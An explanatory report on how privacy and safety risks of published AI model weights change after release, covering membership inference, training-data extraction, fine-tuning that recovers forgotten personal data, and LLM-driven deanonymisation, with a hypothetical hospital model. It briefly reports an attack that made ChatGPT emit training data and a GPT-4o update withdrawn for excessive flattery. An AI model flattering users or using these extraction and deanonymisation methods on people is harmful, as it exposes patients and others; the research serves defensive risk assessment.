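# Re-assessing the privacy and safety risk of AI model weights after their release

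## What is assessed when model weights are released, and what can change afterwards?

An AI model is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer changes these numbers step by step until the model reproduces patterns in its training data. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. A model whose weights are published this way is called an open-weight model.

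Before publishing model weights, a careful developer assesses the risks, above all whether the weights expose people in the training data and whether they could help someone do serious harm. The developer uses this release assessment to decide whether to publish. A re-assessment repeats it later, against the data, attacks, tools and modified versions that exist by then. It is worth repeating because the conditions the first testers took for granted change over time, while the published weights stay the same for as long as copies exist.

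### What people can do with downloaded weights

Anyone who has the weights can study them, change them, share them and run the model on their own computer or a rented one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a scale of access. It runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, to models available through an app or a programming interface, to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that include the training data and code with no restriction on use. Most published models come as downloadable weights without the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore avoids the term "open source" for them, since outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, although they can repurpose it. Privacy is also harder to test, because outsiders usually lack the training records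 to compare the weights with.

A model that someone makes from released weights is a derivative. There are five common ways to make one.

Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and can alter every weight. Training an adapter costs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra weights, which change the model's behaviour when a user adds them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without full retraining, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights.

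Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* tested several open-weight models on medical conversations at 8 bits per weight, because there wasn't enough computing power to run them at full precision.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. Someone collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, researchers trained a teacher on patient records, used it to label public datasets, and trained a student on those labels. The student never trained on the confidential records, so it could not memorise them directly, which makes it easier to share with other hospitals.

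*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight models as often the result of many rounds of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, as Özcan and colleagues note, and standard evaluations often miss the loss. Privacy risk can also change after fine-tuning, according to *Sleeping Secrets* (2026).

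### What the two assessments test

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* how a model's size affects whether its weights, which are only numbers, can contain personal data. A simple linear regression has a few coefficients, which are summary statistics about everybody in the data. A large model has billions of weights, enough to retain details of single records, so it can lie anywhere between a statistical table and a copy of the original records.

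A privacy assessment uses two main tests of whether a model reveals information about its training data. In training-data extraction, testers try to recover passages of that data from the model. In membership inference, they try to decide whether a given record was in the data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on an addiction clinic's records, anyone who shows that a person's record was among them learns something about that person's health.

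A successful attack is evidence of a leak if the testers can rule out chance and bias in the test, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is no leak. Brännvall and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a membership test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and the testers apply it to 1,000 training records. They should expect one flag by chance, and a few more would not stand out. A leak that affects several people in every thousand could therefore pass unnoticed, although European guidance on anonymisation requires the risk to be insignificant for each person.

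*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the same limit. Researchers tried to reconstruct patients' medical histories from a model for electronic health records. The reconstructions improved with more context, but were about as good for patients outside the training data as for patients in it. The researchers reported no reliable reconstruction of individual patients, and limited that finding to the attacks they had evaluated. In a different kind of audit, they assigned random labels to patients before training, looked for traces of those labels afterwards, and detected weak retention across the group. They rightly add that this does not directly establish a leak of clinical information from the original model, but the reconstruction results alone would have made the risk look lower.

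Safety testers first assess the model's capabilities, such as whether it could give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They then test whether the safeguards hold. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The filters offer little protection once the weights are published because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs the model can switch them off. A serious assessment therefore also tests the model after modifying it as a capable attacker would, which is known as worst-case testing.

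Testers also compare the model with existing models and tools to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing it adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that the company published in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. That score is worrying on its own, but other open-weight models of the time, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, performed about as well, so the release added less risk than the score alone suggests. However, each release can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the total risk climbs, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises.

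### What changes while the weights stay fixed

Both assessments describe the weights under certain conditions, and those conditions change. On privacy, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, opened a consultation on new anonymisation guidelines in July 2026. Under these guidelines, as Brännvall and colleagues summarise them, the likelihood of re-identification changes as techniques improve and more outside information appears, and data that once counted as anonymous can become personal data again.

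Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, take a similar view of safety risk in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They judge risk by four things together: the setting in which people use the model, the people or faults that could cause harm, the model's capabilities, and society's ability to absorb the damage. A capability that is acceptable in one society can be unacceptable in a less prepared one.

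For a model that is already public, five things outside the original file deserve attention:

- Auxiliary data is information from outside the model that helps someone identify a person in its training data or draw more from the model. A letter about "a tram driver, 43, with a broken wrist" identifies nobody until the reader finds last week's newspaper report of the accident.
- Known attacks improve, because researchers and criminals keep finding better ways to draw information out of a model or to get past its safeguards. A bicycle lock that withstood every tool on sale in the year of its test may give way to one that reaches the shops later.
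- Derivatives in circulation can behave differently from the version that the developer tested. Neighbours copy out a cake recipe for one another, and at some point a copy loses the warning about nuts.
- Tools around the model, such as software that lets it search the web or run programs, can turn an answer into an action. A navigation system with a faulty map does more damage when it is wired to the steering than when it only reads out directions.
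- The defences of society determine how much harm a given capability can do. A stolen card number lost much of its value to thieves once banks began asking for a code from the owner's phone.

These changes do not all affect risk in the same direction. Better defences lower it, and open weights can contribute to them because defenders can adapt the model too. Privacy benefits less from better defences. Old personal data may become less harmful with time, but nobody can withdraw a published attack, and a leaked dataset rarely disappears. As assessments age, those of safety can therefore turn out to overestimate or underestimate the risk, while those of privacy are more likely to underestimate it.

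### Why developers cannot recall published weights

A developer that hosts its own model can replace a version that turns out to be faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

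Hosting also lets a developer watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. The developer can do neither when people run the weights on their own machines. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Withdrawing a hosted model does not take back the answers it has already given. Brännvall and colleagues note that an attacker can store those answers and apply a stronger attack to them years later. Unlike a publisher of weights, though, the developer of a hosted model still controls what happens to the model from then on.

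A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, so some developers release models in stages. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Staging gives developers more time to find problems before the full release, but the published weights are as hard to recall as any others.

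An assessment has to weigh these risks against the benefits of releasing the weights. Outside researchers can examine the model for bias and security flaws and check the developer's claims, and some of that work requires the weights. Organisations can run the model on their own premises, so sensitive data never goes to another company's server. Groups that cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or a specialised job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Releasing the weights also helps with re-assessment, since anyone who has them can run a new test without asking permission.

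### A hospital model from year 0 to year 2

In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals takes an open-weight language model in year 0 and trains it further on 200,000 discharge letters, which doctors write when a patient goes home. Staff remove names, addresses and identity numbers from the letters before training. The model drafts and summarises such letters well, other hospitals ask for it, and the group considers publishing the weights.

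Its testers first check privacy by giving the model the opening lines of 1,000 of the letters to see whether it continues them word for word. They then run the best membership inference attack they can find in the literature. They recover no passage that identifies a patient, and their guesses about membership are barely better than chance. For the safety test, they ask the model for help with poisons and the misuse of prescription drugs. It refuses nearly every request, and the few answers it does give contain nothing that isn't in a pharmacology textbook. The group publishes the weights with both test reports.

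SweDeClin-BERT, a Swedish model for clinical text, is available to academics worldwide. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* suggests assessing the privacy risk of such models one by one, because they differ so much. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* explains that de-identified text can still contain device identifiers, medication names or telling patterns, which a model may memorise and which reveal more when combined with outside data. An early sign of the risk came in 2020 from word embeddings, a simpler technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. For *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, researchers built embeddings from 400,000 doctors' notes after removing personal information. The removal missed some full names, and the researchers could reconstruct up to 411 of 600 of them from the embeddings.

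The risk also depends on how much an attacker already knows. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) studies a language model further trained on patient notes, much like the invented one, and varies the attacks according to what someone might plausibly know about the patient. The invented group's testers assumed an attacker who had only the opening lines of a letter.

By year 2 other people have made five derivatives of the hospital model:

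| Derivative | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Clinic version | A private clinic fine-tuned all the weights on its own letters |
| Billing adapter | A software firm trained an adapter that suggests billing codes |
| Chat merge | A hobbyist merged the model with a general chatbot that refuses very little |
| Laptop version | A volunteer quantized the weights so that the model runs on an ordinary laptop |
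| Student model | A start-up distilled the model into a smaller one and published it under a new name |

In those two years, thieves also put a stolen list of one hospital's appointments online, with names, dates and departments. A research team published a stronger membership inference attack, and some users connected the model to software that searches the web and sends messages. Pharmacies tightened their checks on unusual orders. The file that the hospitals published has not changed, and the two test reports still correctly describe what the testers found in year 0. But the testers had no stolen list to match against the letters, did not have the newer attack, and never saw any of the five derivatives.

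## What can later data and better attacks reveal about people in the training data?

By year 2, someone attacking the hospital model has the stolen appointment list, the stronger membership inference attack, and more computing power for the same money. How much these help depends on how membership inference and extraction work, and researchers disagree about how well either method works on large language models.

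### Membership inference as a choice between two explanations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training data, so the model usually predicts a passage from that data slightly better than a comparable new one. Membership inference uses such differences to infer whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) used it against classification models from commercial services run by companies such as Google and Amazon. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records.

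The simplest attack flags a record as training data if the model predicts it well, so it also flags predictable records that the model was not trained on. Any model trained on medical letters gives a high probability to "the patient went home in good condition", whether or not the letter being tested was in its training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, addressed this with the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target, half of them with the record in question and half without it. These extra models go by the name of shadow models or reference models. Each one gives the record a score, which is higher the better the model predicts it. The scores form two bell curves, one for the models that trained on the record and one for those that did not. The attacker then finds the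 target model's score on both curves and divides:

Λ = (likelihood of this score if the record was in the training data) ÷ (likelihood of this score if it was not)

If such a score is 40 times as common among models that trained on the letter as among the others, Λ is 40, which is strong evidence of membership. An easy letter scores high whether or not the model trained on it, so its ratio stays near 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, shows that no other test catches more members at the same rate of false alarms, provided the tester knows both likelihoods exactly. Attackers can only estimate them, so later attacks could do better.

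Such a test is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of members it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Many earlier studies reported average accuracy instead, and Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why that misleads. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people, while the second is useless because it is barely better than chance for everyone.

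The same thing happened in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The simple attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images that the model predicted best, where the attack should have been surest of membership. When the researchers allowed one false alarm per thousand non-members, the simple attack detected practically no members and LiRA detected 8.4% of them, although LiRA's average accuracy was only 63.8%, compared with 59.4% for the simple attack. On a small language model, the detection rate rose from 0.1% with the simple attack to 1.4% with LiRA. Both attacks ran against the same models, so an assessor who had only the simple attack would have reported that nobody could confidently identify any of the training images, even though LiRA could identify about one in twelve.

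### What a stolen list adds to an unchanged test

New outside data can have as large an effect as a new attack. Suppose a company that types up doctors' dictation leaks 100,000 medical letters from many hospitals, all without names. The attacker wants to know which of them the hospital group used for training, because those letters must describe the group's own patients. The group used 1,000 of them, or 1%. The attacker's test has a detection rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags 100 of the training letters and 99 of the others. A flagged letter therefore has about a 50% chance of having been used for training.

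Then the appointment list appears online. The attacker keeps only the letters whose date and department match an entry on the list, which leaves 2,000 letters, 600 of them members. The same test now flags 60 members and one or two of the 1,400 non-members, so a flagged letter has about a 98% chance of being a member. The list also gives the names of the patients who were in that department that day.

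If s is the share of members among the candidates, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

confidence = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

This gives 50% when s = 0.01 and 98% when s = 0.3. The attacker now gets 60 correct hits instead of 100, but can act on nearly all of them. Even if the hospitals had measured d and f perfectly in year 0, they could not have known what confidence an attacker would reach in year 2, because s depends on data that did not exist yet.

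The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% in the smaller pool, but it may rise. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble members. A list that narrows the pool to one hospital's departments leaves many such non-members. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1%, the confidence would be 81% instead of 98%, still far above the original 50%.

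Attackers also have trouble setting the threshold above which they flag a record. Researchers often tune it on the target model's own training data, which a real attacker does not have. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tuned it only on shadow models, and attacked models whose developers had taken the usual steps against overfitting (fitting training examples much better than new ones). On CIFAR-10, an average of 91% of flags were then correct if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was. For models that started from a pre-trained one, the average was 71% at one in ten, with wide variation from model to model. The models were trained on images and purchase records, so these figures do not carry over directly to language models, but they show that an attacker may be nearly certain of a flag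 when such flags are wrong a third of the time. That uncertainty gives the people concerned some deniability, although Jebreel and Sánchez add that an attacker can still use a doubtful flag to decide whom to investigate further.

### Why the number of attempts matters in extraction

In training-data extraction the attacker wants the text itself. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

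1 − (1 − q)^n

If a single attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. Nobody counts or limits attempts on downloaded weights, so the number of attempts, n, depends on the attacker's budget and grows as computation gets cheaper.

Suppose the hospital group's testers made one attempt at each of their 1,000 letters, and each attempt had a 0.001 chance of recovering the letter. They would have had a 37% chance of recovering none. Someone who later made 3,000 attempts at each letter could expect to recover about 950 of them.

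Testers who have both the weights and the text can avoid this trap because they can calculate q without sampling. They run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. A passage of 50 tokens at 90% each has a q of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An assessment that records q for each passage stays useful, since anyone can later put a new n into the formula.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, is an early example of extraction results changing while a model's weights stayed the same. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports about 600 training examples recovered from it and confirmed by hand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports 165,628 different memorised passages from the same model and estimates a total of about 692,000. An assessor who relied on the first figure would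 have underestimated the leak by a factor of more than 200. Part of the increase comes from automatic checking, which covered far more output than people could inspect.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated q, the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.001. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

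Bestsellers probably appear in training data many times, as copies and quotations, while a discharge letter may appear once, so the result is weak evidence of how much of an ordinary letter a model retains. More relevant to letters is the same paper's remark that Cooper and colleagues' more recent work can often recover a passage with a q of about 0.001 almost word for word in a single try. If a release assessment had dismissed such passages because recovering them would take thousands of attempts, the better method would have made it outdated even if computation had not become any cheaper.

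Later data and better attacks can reveal only so much. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish text that a model has memorised from text that somebody could realistically extract. To detect memorisation, they compare a book from the training data with a newer book by the same author, which the model cannot have seen. A passage counts as memorised if its q is higher than that of every passage in the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but with 100,000 attempts per passage an attacker could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% with small errors allowed.

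For the weakest memorised passages, q is about 10^−21. At 1,000 attempts per second, a likely success would take nearly seven times the age of the universe, so cheaper computers would make no practical difference. The passages in between are the ones to watch in a re-assessment, because the model demonstrably retains them and a better way of searching its possible outputs could make some of them practical to extract.

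The 2026 study also shows how testers can overstate a leak. Cooper and colleagues prompted another open model, OLMo 2 32B, with 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next ten. It did so exactly in 7.54% of cases. For passages written after its training, which it could not have memorised, the rate was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was good prediction. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the few matches in the second group came from a passage that turned out to be in the training data. This makes privacy testing harder, because a date of birth or a diagnosis takes up only a few tokens, and recall is hardest to tell from a good guess at that length.

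The formula gives the chance that the letter appears somewhere in the output, but an attacker who does not already have the letter must also pick it out from what may be thousands of invented letters that look just as real. Membership inference can help, which is another reason why Carlini and colleagues insist on few false alarms. Outside data can help too, since an invented letter is unlikely to match a real entry on a stolen appointment list.

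### How well membership inference works on large language models

The case against membership inference is strongest for large language models that train on their data only once, because each document is a tiny part of what the model learns from. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that repetition in language blurs the line between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. A text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and a reworded letter can keep all its sensitive content without matching the original string.

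Reports of successful attacks on such models often rested on a flawed comparison. Researchers treated texts from before the end of a model's training as members of the training data and later texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed by detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues, who beat the best reported attacks on several benchmarks of this kind with classifiers that had no access to the model.

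A failed attack was also hard to interpret, because the attacks researchers had tried on large models mostly used little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, settled part of the question by using much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 of them in each LiRA attack.

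They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models trained on a single pass through the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Adding reference models helped less and less, and going from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Cheaper computation alone would therefore not make this attack much stronger.

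Repetition made membership easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text's membership and how easily they could extract the text, so a model that passes one of these tests can still fail the other.

Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment so far. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training procedure of its OLMo models, so the researchers could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training almost exactly. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar kind, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own version, which had seen the same data except for the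 parts they replaced.

For documents that the model had seen once, the comparison with the twin gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the members. At that setting, a flag is correct 0.8% of the time if one candidate in 500 is a member, 17% if one in 20 is, and 79% if one in two is. A flag is therefore nearly useless when the candidates come from the open internet, but it can be useful when outside data has already narrowed the pool.

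No real attacker has the exact twin, so the researchers also tried two comparison models that an attacker could obtain. One was a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from just before the last stage of training. The other was trained separately on the same data in a different order.

| Comparison model | AUC | Members detected at 1% false alarms, with a threshold for each type of document | Document pairs needed to show training on a collection |
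|---|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| Separate run on the same data | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

A developer who publishes the training recipe or an earlier version some years after the model therefore gives attackers a better comparison, even though the model's weights don't change. Detection also depends on the type of document. With the exact twin and a threshold set on similar posts, the researchers detected 52% of the posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect than long ones, so routine medical letters may also be vulnerable, although the study didn't test any.

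Repetition raised the risk again. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate for scientific papers was 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs. As the last column of the table shows, evidence that is too weak for one document adds up over several, and a chronically ill patient may have a dozen letters. The researchers warn that combining documents works only if the attacker can compare them with well-matched documents from outside the training data. Training on scientific papers also made similar papers that the model had never seen more predictable, and this shift was larger than the effect of membership itself. An attacker without a matched comparison could mistake the shift for membership, and adding more documents would not correct the mistake.

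Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, go further and argue that such attacks are unsound as proof. To convince a court, someone would have to show that the attack rarely flags data that the model did not train on. Measuring that properly would require training versions of the model without the data in question, but outsiders don't know the full training set and can't afford to retrain a large model. Zhang and colleagues propose three sound alternatives: extracting the data itself from the model, or adding either hidden marks or random test records, known as canaries, to the data before training.

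The argument is convincing about proof, but it offers patients limited reassurance, because a blackmailer or an insurer can act on a suspicion that no court would accept. People whom the attack flags by mistake can be harmed too. The hospital group, unlike an outsider, knows which letters it used and can keep comparable ones out of training, so it can measure the false-alarm rate itself.

### Linking a nameless text to a person

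Removing names protects people only as long as nobody can link the rest of the text to them. Older research cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Linking free text to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours, which in practice protected almost everyone. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection.

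The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

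In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the web search with a fixed set of candidate LinkedIn profiles and compared their method with an older matching technique. At settings where 99% of each method's matches were correct, the language models identified 45.1% of the users and the older technique 0.1%. Most of the gain came from having a language model assess the leading candidates, since the search step alone identified only 4.4%.

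These users are easier targets than most because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. Removing the links afterwards does not make the rest of their writing more guarded. Most of the larger experiments also always included the right person among the candidates. When the right person may be missing, more of the matches will be wrong, just as more of a membership test's positive results are wrong when members are rare.

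A smaller test is closer to the hospital's situation. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists, after removing identifying details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 who discussed their past research. They judged that it identified nine of these scientists correctly and two wrongly. They could not fully verify the matches, but a cheap tool still undid Anthropic's protection for some participants.

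A recovered discharge letter describes one person with the name removed, which is the kind of text these methods work on, though nobody in this study tried to identify people from passages extracted from a model. In year 0 the hospital group's testers could reasonably have treated a letter about "a tram driver, 43, with a broken wrist" as harmless. By year 2 they would have to assume that anyone who recovers it can, for the price of a cup of coffee, have a machine search for the tram driver.

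### Memorised facts and inferred facts

A language model can also reveal something about a person who was never in its training data, by combining general knowledge with text that the person wrote. A human reader might work out in the same way which city someone lives in from their complaints about a tram line. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer personal attributes of writers from their texts. Neither anonymising the texts first nor the training meant to make models behave responsibly reliably prevented this.

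A model's answer may not show whether it memorised a fact or inferred it. If the hospital model completes a letter about a patient on insulin with the word "diabetes", it may have memorised the letter or just learned what insulin is for. A fair test compares the model's answers about patients in the training data with its answers about similar patients who were not in it. The audit of the health-records model included this comparison, without which the correct reconstructions would have looked like a leak.

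A correct guess about an illness can harm a patient as much as a leaked record. Leaving a letter out of the training data prevents the model from memorising it but does not prevent inference from other texts. The hospital model memorised nothing new after training ended, but later attacks can extract more of what it had already memorised. Inference does not depend on the hospital model, because an attacker can use whichever model is best at the time, and by year 2 that is probably a newer one. An attacker might also combine the two methods by extracting half a letter from the hospital model, having a newer model infer the patient's age and occupation from it, and then looking for a matching name on the stolen list.

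## How do fine-tuned versions change the privacy risk?

A fine-tuned version can expose both the people whose data went into the released model and those whose data somebody added later. In year 0 the hospital group tested its model for leaks about its own patients. It did not test how further training might affect leaks from their letters, and it could not test for leaks about a clinic's patients because their letters were not yet in any model.

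### Recovering data that a model no longer produces

Training a neural network on new data often makes it worse at what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This would protect the people in the older data only if forgotten information, such as an address, could not be recovered. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a little more training could recover it.

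They first trained GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. To make it forget the addresses in them, they then trained it on Wikipedia articles until it hardly ever gave the right email address for a name. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 genuine pairs of names and addresses and asked it for about 10,000 other addresses. The largest version got 0.11% of them right before this fine-tuning and 35.19% after it.

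The usual extraction test would have missed most of this. On a slightly smaller GPT-2, the researchers recovered at most 0.07% of the addresses by prompting with up to 100 tokens of the text that came before an address in the original email, compared with 32.10% by fine-tuning on the pairs. The hospital group's testers relied on the weaker kind of test, prompting with the opening lines of letters.

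Chen and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity at each stage. The patterns for names and addresses had largely survived the Wikipedia training in most layers and had changed mainly in the last one. This may explain why so little further training was enough to recover the names and addresses.

Much of the 35% probably comes from guessing, though. Anyone who has seen a few Enron addresses can guess that John Smith's is something like john.smith@enron.com. For addresses outside Enron, the recovery rate was only 3.71%, which is still about 20 times the rate before fine-tuning. For social security numbers, which nobody can guess from a user name, the recovery rate was 2.08%.

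*The Janus Interface* also reports tests on two commercial fine-tuning services. After training on ten Enron addresses, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the right address for 699 of 1,000 other people. Meta's LLaMA-2, which cost less than $20 to fine-tune, gave none, even after 100 examples, probably because Meta had left websites with a lot of personal information out of its training data. Outsiders don't know exactly what either company trained on, so these tests can't show whether a correct address was memorized or guessed.

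*Sleeping Secrets* provides the missing control by comparing two matched versions of a GPT-2 model, only one of which had trained on the 100 addresses the researchers were looking for. The researchers added the same adapter to both. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% on the version that had trained on the addresses and stayed at 13% on the other. A model could therefore guess about 13 of the addresses without having seen them in training, and the adapter did not improve its guessing. The researchers made the adapter's training examples from the model's own output, so the attack requires no real private records. Across six models with up to 4 billion weights, the adapter increased recovery by 6 to 21 addresses per hundred.

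The same study contains the best evidence that overwriting can work. When the researchers paired invented people with random addresses, a model gave 95% of the addresses correctly at first, 1% after further training on other text, and 2% after the attack. Explicit unlearning (training meant to suppress particular information) also held up well against the attack, with recovery going from 71.0% to 71.3% in a moderate version and staying at 32.0% in a stronger one. Arbitrary details such as a file number may therefore be fairly safe once later training has overwritten them. A diagnosis may be less safe because it is less arbitrary and fits the rest of the letter.

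However, fine-tuning doesn't always overwrite much memorised text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that fine-tuning Meditron-7B, a medical language model, only slightly reduced the amount of text it had memorised from its earlier medical training. The model also memorised some of the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning can expose old training data even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that training on some people's data can make a model reproduce similar-looking data about others from earlier in its training. This effect accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. Adding personal data also increased the memorisation of other personal data by a factor of up to about 7.5. A clinic that fine-tunes the hospital model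 on its own letters could therefore expose the hospital group's patients without knowing it.

### What fine-tuning recovers from books

Researchers have also looked at whole books, because a long exact match is less likely to be a guess than a short address is. Chat training, which teaches a model to answer questions and decline some requests, makes memorised text harder to extract but does not remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes an attack that made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate.

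In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects the amount of a book that Llama 3.1 405B reproduces. Meta published this model both before and after chat training. The researchers gave the model summaries of passages from a book and sampled 100 answers per summary. They counted a word of the book as covered if it lay in a run of at least five words that the model reproduced. Coverage was 92.0% for the base model and 10.5% to 24.5% after chat training. When they fine-tuned the chat version on English translations of Haruki Murakami's novels, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern.

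Cooper (2026), who led the earlier work on extracting books, rejects this measure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper argues that five words can match by chance and that researchers usually require about 37. The summaries also supply names, events and their order, so a good model can rebuild short phrases it never memorised. In the study's main experiments, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, 24 of the 243 book-model pairs had a reported coverage of 20% to 51% but no matching run longer than 20 words.

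Liu and colleagues measured how much text matches by chance by comparing books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.1%, well below the averages of 35.2% and 48.5% in their two main experiments. This addresses the objection about chance but not the one about summaries, because the models generated the text from summaries of other books. The study doesn't include a test on books published after the models' training, which would address both objections.

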